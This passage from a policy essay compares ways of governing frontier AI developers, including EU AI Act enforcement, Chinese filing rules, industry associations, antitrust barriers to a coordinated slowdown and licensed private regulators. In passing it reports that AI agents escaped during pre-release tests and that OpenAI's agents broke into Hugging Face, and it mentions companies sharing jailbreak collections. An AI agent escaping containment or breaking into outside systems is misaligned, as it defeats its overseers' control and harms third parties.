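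In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. By 6 December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies. Four months after gaining its powers, it had not opened a formal case against either company.

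Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before release and both companies' agents escaped during tests. The people Bloomberg spoke to thought the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That view has some support in the Act's wording, because the duty to assess systemic risk covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. If the companies win, the EU's rules will not cover testing before release, when some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened.

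The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A regulator that expects trade retaliation may demand less from companies.

Industry did win delays elsewhere in the Act. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also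 banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Enforcement against general-purpose models began on schedule, so the omnibus gave no extra time to the companies that had negotiated a code.

### How firmly the European rules bind

The Act has as much legal force as any AI rule discussed so far, even though the Code itself is voluntary. The Code makes the Act more precise, with the large exception that each company decides how much risk is acceptable, as under the Seoul commitments. But the company must explain its criteria to the AI Office, which can challenge them.

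The rules cover every provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including Meta and Chinese companies that did not sign the code of practice. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. The Act largely does not cover models that a company uses only in-house and outside Europe, while SB 53 requires reports on catastrophic risks from in-house use.

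The AI Office has strong formal powers to check on companies. It can demand documents and access to a model, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model under rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In practice, most of its information comes from the companies. In an open letter described by Uuk, three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. In July 2026 the Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and the Commission had asked for 38 more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

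The highest fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. If breaking a rule would save this company €200 million, the maximum fine deters it only when the chance of paying is above one in three. A recall could cost much more, because the company would lose its European sales of that model. These penalties are far heavier than California's, but nobody yet knows how likely the Commission is to use them.

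### China's version

Chinese companies also help write technical rules for AI, but the state decides who takes part and what the rules are for. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This filing works much like a licence, because a company that doesn't satisfy the regulator can't launch. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

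The detail is in standards from a national cybersecurity committee known as TC260, whose working groups include companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Its 2024 standard for generative AI is more precise than anything in the European Code. It requires a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

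Those tests mostly concern the content a model generates. The first category of risk in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and commercial misconduct. A model could pass them and still be able to break into another company's servers. The filing rule is therefore firmly binding but requires little protection against catastrophic risk. It also applies only to services offered to the public, so it doesn't cover a model that a company is still testing.

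Companies can win concessions in China too. The regulator's April 2023 draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate, but under the final version they had to take effective measures to improve its accuracy. The government wants a successful AI industry, which gives developers some bargaining power even without an open legislature to lobby.

In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and study the risks of advanced systems. These promises resemble the White House commitments of 2023 and, like them, set no penalty. But a research institute under the industry ministry helps run the alliance, so a company that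 ignores its promises risks offending officials whose goodwill it needs. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this risk affects what companies do.

China's amended cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI that calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision but gives developers few specific duties. In November 2026 the economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the news site ifeng reported. Such standards could cover models before release, which the filing rules do not.

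The Chinese system is closer to Schmitter's state corporatism than to the societal kind. Swedish unions and employers built their own organisations and could refuse a deal. In China, officials sponsor the industry's alliance, the only legal union federation answers to the Communist Party, and no independent campaign group can sue a developer or the regulator for doing too little. The government can therefore impose a rule on the whole industry quickly, but nobody outside the state can insist on more safety than the leadership wants. This may be why the filing tests cover political content in such detail and include so little on loss of control.

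## Does AI have what made corporatist bargains work?

AI has only some of the conditions that helped corporatist bargains succeed. The leading developers are few enough to negotiate together, and most already belong to the same trade association. But that association cannot bind its members to an agreement, antitrust law discourages them from agreeing to slow down, and the people most at risk have no representative who can refuse a weak deal.

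### An association that can bind its members

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing frontier developers have to a peak association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. According to its *Our mission*, the Forum supports safety standards, advances research and helps companies share information with governments and researchers. Its members fund it, and their representatives oversee it.

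Under the criteria in its *Membership*, the Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that show they can develop or deploy frontier models, show that their safety reviews could delay a release, and promise at least three years of funding. But the criteria set no penalty for a member that later weakens its safeguards. The Forum also doesn't lobby, so it can't strike a deal with a government on its members' behalf, as the Swedish employers' confederation did. The White House had to get each company's signature on the September accord separately, and two of the six signatories, Nvidia and SpaceX, were not on the Forum's membership list.

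In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share three kinds of information: flaws in their models, threats such as likely attackers, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes this sharing as voluntary and open only to members. Its *Progress Update* reports that companies have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), three members also used the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. Every member gains from such cooperation, so it is little evidence of whether the Forum could persuade a member to delay a profitable model.

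Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a stronger body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They are basing it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. But federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA. A broker that FINRA expels must stop dealing with the public, whereas a developer that left the new authority could keep training models. The three companies have not said what enforcement powers the authority would have.

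Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, and in July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments.

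A peak association needs the support of most of its industry, but the proposed AI standards body already has opponents. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A different group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, launched in July and had more than 120 members by August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Schmitter would have expected several associations with overlapping aims under pluralism.

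Even a united American industry could not discipline developers abroad. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of powerful models, so users can remove the safeguards. Because these models have usually trailed the best American ones, a domestic bargain could still cover the most advanced systems for a while.

### Permission to coordinate

Unions and employers can set wages together because American and European competition law largely exempts collective bargaining. It has no such exemption for competing AI companies that agree on how fast to develop their products.

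Within nine hours of Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown, the leaders of three rival developers had publicly supported it (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

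*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements by the companies and their staff. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

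The suit may well fail, because four executives who publicly support an idea have not necessarily agreed to carry it out. But good intentions are not a reliable defence. An engineers' society barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can also collect three times their losses, so even a modest chance of defeat gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep it out of such talks.

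Federal officials have shown little interest in granting an antitrust waiver. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the chair of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions together. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they also suggest how to structure safety talks in the meantime.

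Their suspicion is reasonable. A cartel profits by restricting what its members produce, and a joint slowdown would do the same. If four developers each planned to spend $10 billion on their next model and all waited a year, they would postpone $40 billion of spending without losing customers to one another. An official could not easily tell whether fear or profit motivated the agreement. Joint work on testing methods is easier to defend, because it costs the companies money and leaves them free to compete.

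In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed one but wanted guidance from regulators. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, had asked regulators in May to define "safe harbors" for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for coordination than the debate suggests.

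Agency guidance would probably be enough to protect developers who share information about dangerous flaws. It would give less protection to an agreement on pace, because an agency's promise not to sue does not stop private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers. Only Congress could reliably block those suits. For now, American law makes it safer for rival developers to lobby together for a strict statute than to adopt the same limits by private agreement.

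### Someone who can refuse a weak deal

Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and unions are especially weak in the technology industry. The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees launched in 2021, began without formal bargaining rights. Unions elsewhere have negotiated over AI, but mostly to protect jobs. Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI after a long strike in 2023. A Swedish safety steward faced the same dangers from a machine as the workers who chose her, whereas AI developers' employees are only a tiny fraction of the people a dangerous model could harm.

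Those employees do have some power, because their skills are scarce. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. But they used that power to bring back a chief executive, and many of them also owned shares that a slowdown could make less valuable.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The letter shows that concern inside the industry extends well beyond a few people who have resigned. But the signatories did not threaten to stop work, and they have no organisation that could negotiate for them. The subscribers' lawsuit now cites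 the letter as evidence that the companies were beginning to coordinate.

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, although talking to it was his job. The researchers also feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

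Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A developer needs rules on confidential information, particularly if it lets evaluators see its unreleased models. But whatever the reason for these dismissals, an employer that can dismiss the people who deal with its outside evaluators has a lot of control over the evaluations. Swedish law protects safety stewards from retaliation for doing their job. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover reports to officials or to responsible people inside the company, so they don't cover reports to METR.

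### Years of bargaining and months of change

Europe's directive on parental leave took 13 years from the first proposal. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that an expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in three years. Talks that began with six companies might not end until thousands could build the same model.

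A rule can also become outdated as the technology changes. Ball points out that many thresholds based on a model's training were set by people who did not anticipate reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He proposes regulating companies instead of individual models, so that a rule would also cover their internal systems and research practices.

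Corporatist countries partly solved this problem through permanent bodies where unions and employers could revise a limit without reopening the whole bargain. An AI agreement would similarly need to settle who can change the required tests, and how quickly, instead of fixing the tests for ten years.

Permanent bodies also gave each side a reason to keep its word, because a union that felt cheated could retaliate in the next pay round. AI companies deal with governments repeatedly too, but the parties change. Inflection was one of the first seven companies to sign the 2023 White House commitments, and within nine months Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff. A more serious problem is that some developers may expect the next two or three years to decide who leads the industry, in which case they would care little about losing the government's trust in 2030. In Glachant's model,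 companies that give little weight to the future break unenforceable agreements more easily.

### What can anyone measure?

Sulphur dioxide emissions can be measured in tonnes, so if a company agrees to halve them, there is little room for argument about whether it succeeded. Nobody can measure catastrophic risk in this way. If a safety agreement cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% a year to 1%, the chance of going ten years without one would rise only from 82% to 90%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence that the agreement had worked.

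Negotiators therefore have to choose substitutes, such as how often a model refuses to help with a weapon, how long outside testers had access to it, or how quickly the company reported an incident. These measures are useful, and a government can check them. But a developer's test results could improve more than its safety, just as the European car-makers' test results improved more than their actual emissions. Changing the tests and keeping them secret would help, but it would also make the results harder for the public to assess.

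### Leaving, or pointing to China

UBS could threaten to move its headquarters when Switzerland proposed stricter capital rules. An AI developer can also change its legal address, but its data centres, power supplies and engineers are harder to move. Moving would not exempt it from a law that covers every model on sale in a market, as the EU's AI Act does. The developer can still withhold its products from that market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new model in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable.

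A more effective argument for American developers is that strict rules would let China overtake the United States. David Sacks and others made this argument on the day of Amodei's essay. Amodei partly accepts it, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese developers, and that slowing down more would endanger national security.

His own later proposal shows how tight that limit could be. If American companies were eight months ahead and had to wait three months before using each new model to build the next, the third wait would eliminate their lead, assuming Chinese developers did not slow down. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because each wait may set the companies back by less than three months. Some Chinese developers may also depend on copying American models, as American companies complain, in which case a slowdown in the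 United States would slow them too.

The fear of losing to China is useful to companies whether or not it is justified because, like UBS's threat to leave, it gives a government a reason to accept a weaker agreement. An agreement with China would reduce that fear, but no association of American companies can negotiate one.

### A third seat

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed tripartism, a way to supply the missing counterweight without a strong union. A public-interest group would have the right to see all the information the regulator sees, to join negotiations between the regulator and the company, and to take the company to court with the same powers as the regulator.

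The proposal is meant mainly to guard against regulatory capture. If a company could persuade its regulator to ignore a violation half the time, and could independently persuade the public-interest group half the time, both would ignore it only a quarter of the time. The group's right to sue matters most, because without it the company and the regulator could hear the group out and then sign what they had already agreed. The Steelworkers' union had that kind of power in the benzene dispute, and it got the limit it wanted. American environmental laws often let citizens sue polluters directly, but only California's attorney general can seek the fines in SB 53.

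Choosing the group is difficult because no organisation represents everyone whom AI might harm, and some groups that work on AI policy take money from developers. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted groups to compete for the seat, so that a rival could replace one that grew too close to industry. A group could also be too zealous and block a sensible agreement to please its donors.

The right to full information creates a further problem for AI, because someone could learn from a regulator's files how to steal a model or make it help with a biological weapon. Security clearances would reduce that risk, but they would let the government decide which critics could take part. A law could limit what the group sees to the company's test results and commitments, and let cleared experts examine the rest.

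### Private regulators with a licence

Ball proposes that the government license several private bodies to oversee frontier developers. Developers would join voluntarily, and those that met their chosen body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball also argues that such a body could pass safety information between competitors who would risk breaking antitrust law if they shared it directly.

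California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took a similar approach. In its original form, the attorney general would have chosen the private regulators, and a developer whose model they had certified would have had a defence in lawsuits over injuries. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, describe a bill in Ohio under which a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Their version gives the government a larger role. It would decide which outcomes matter, such as preventing biological attacks, and the private bodies would design and run the tests. (Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this approach, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal.)

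These private regulators could hire specialists faster than a government agency and replace outdated tests without new legislation. But a developer will join only if it fears lawsuits enough to want the protection. Ball's version protects developers against claims over customers' misuse, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests, not because a customer misused them.

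The main objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. If a strict regulator delays a release by two months and costs a developer $400 million in sales, while a lenient one takes a week and costs $50 million, the developer saves $350 million by choosing the lenient one. Something similar happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. The agencies, though officially recognised by the SEC, gave their highest rating to many securities that later collapsed.

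Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and Hadfield and Freedman would let the government withdraw the licence of a regulator that lost its independence. That threat works only if officials notice that a regulator is too lenient before a disaster happens. This would be difficult, because even a lenient regulator would usually go years without a catastrophe.

The government could instead assign a regulator to each developer, which would remove the reward for leniency. Congress considered this remedy for credit ratings in 2010 but ended up asking the SEC to study it, and the SEC never adopted it.
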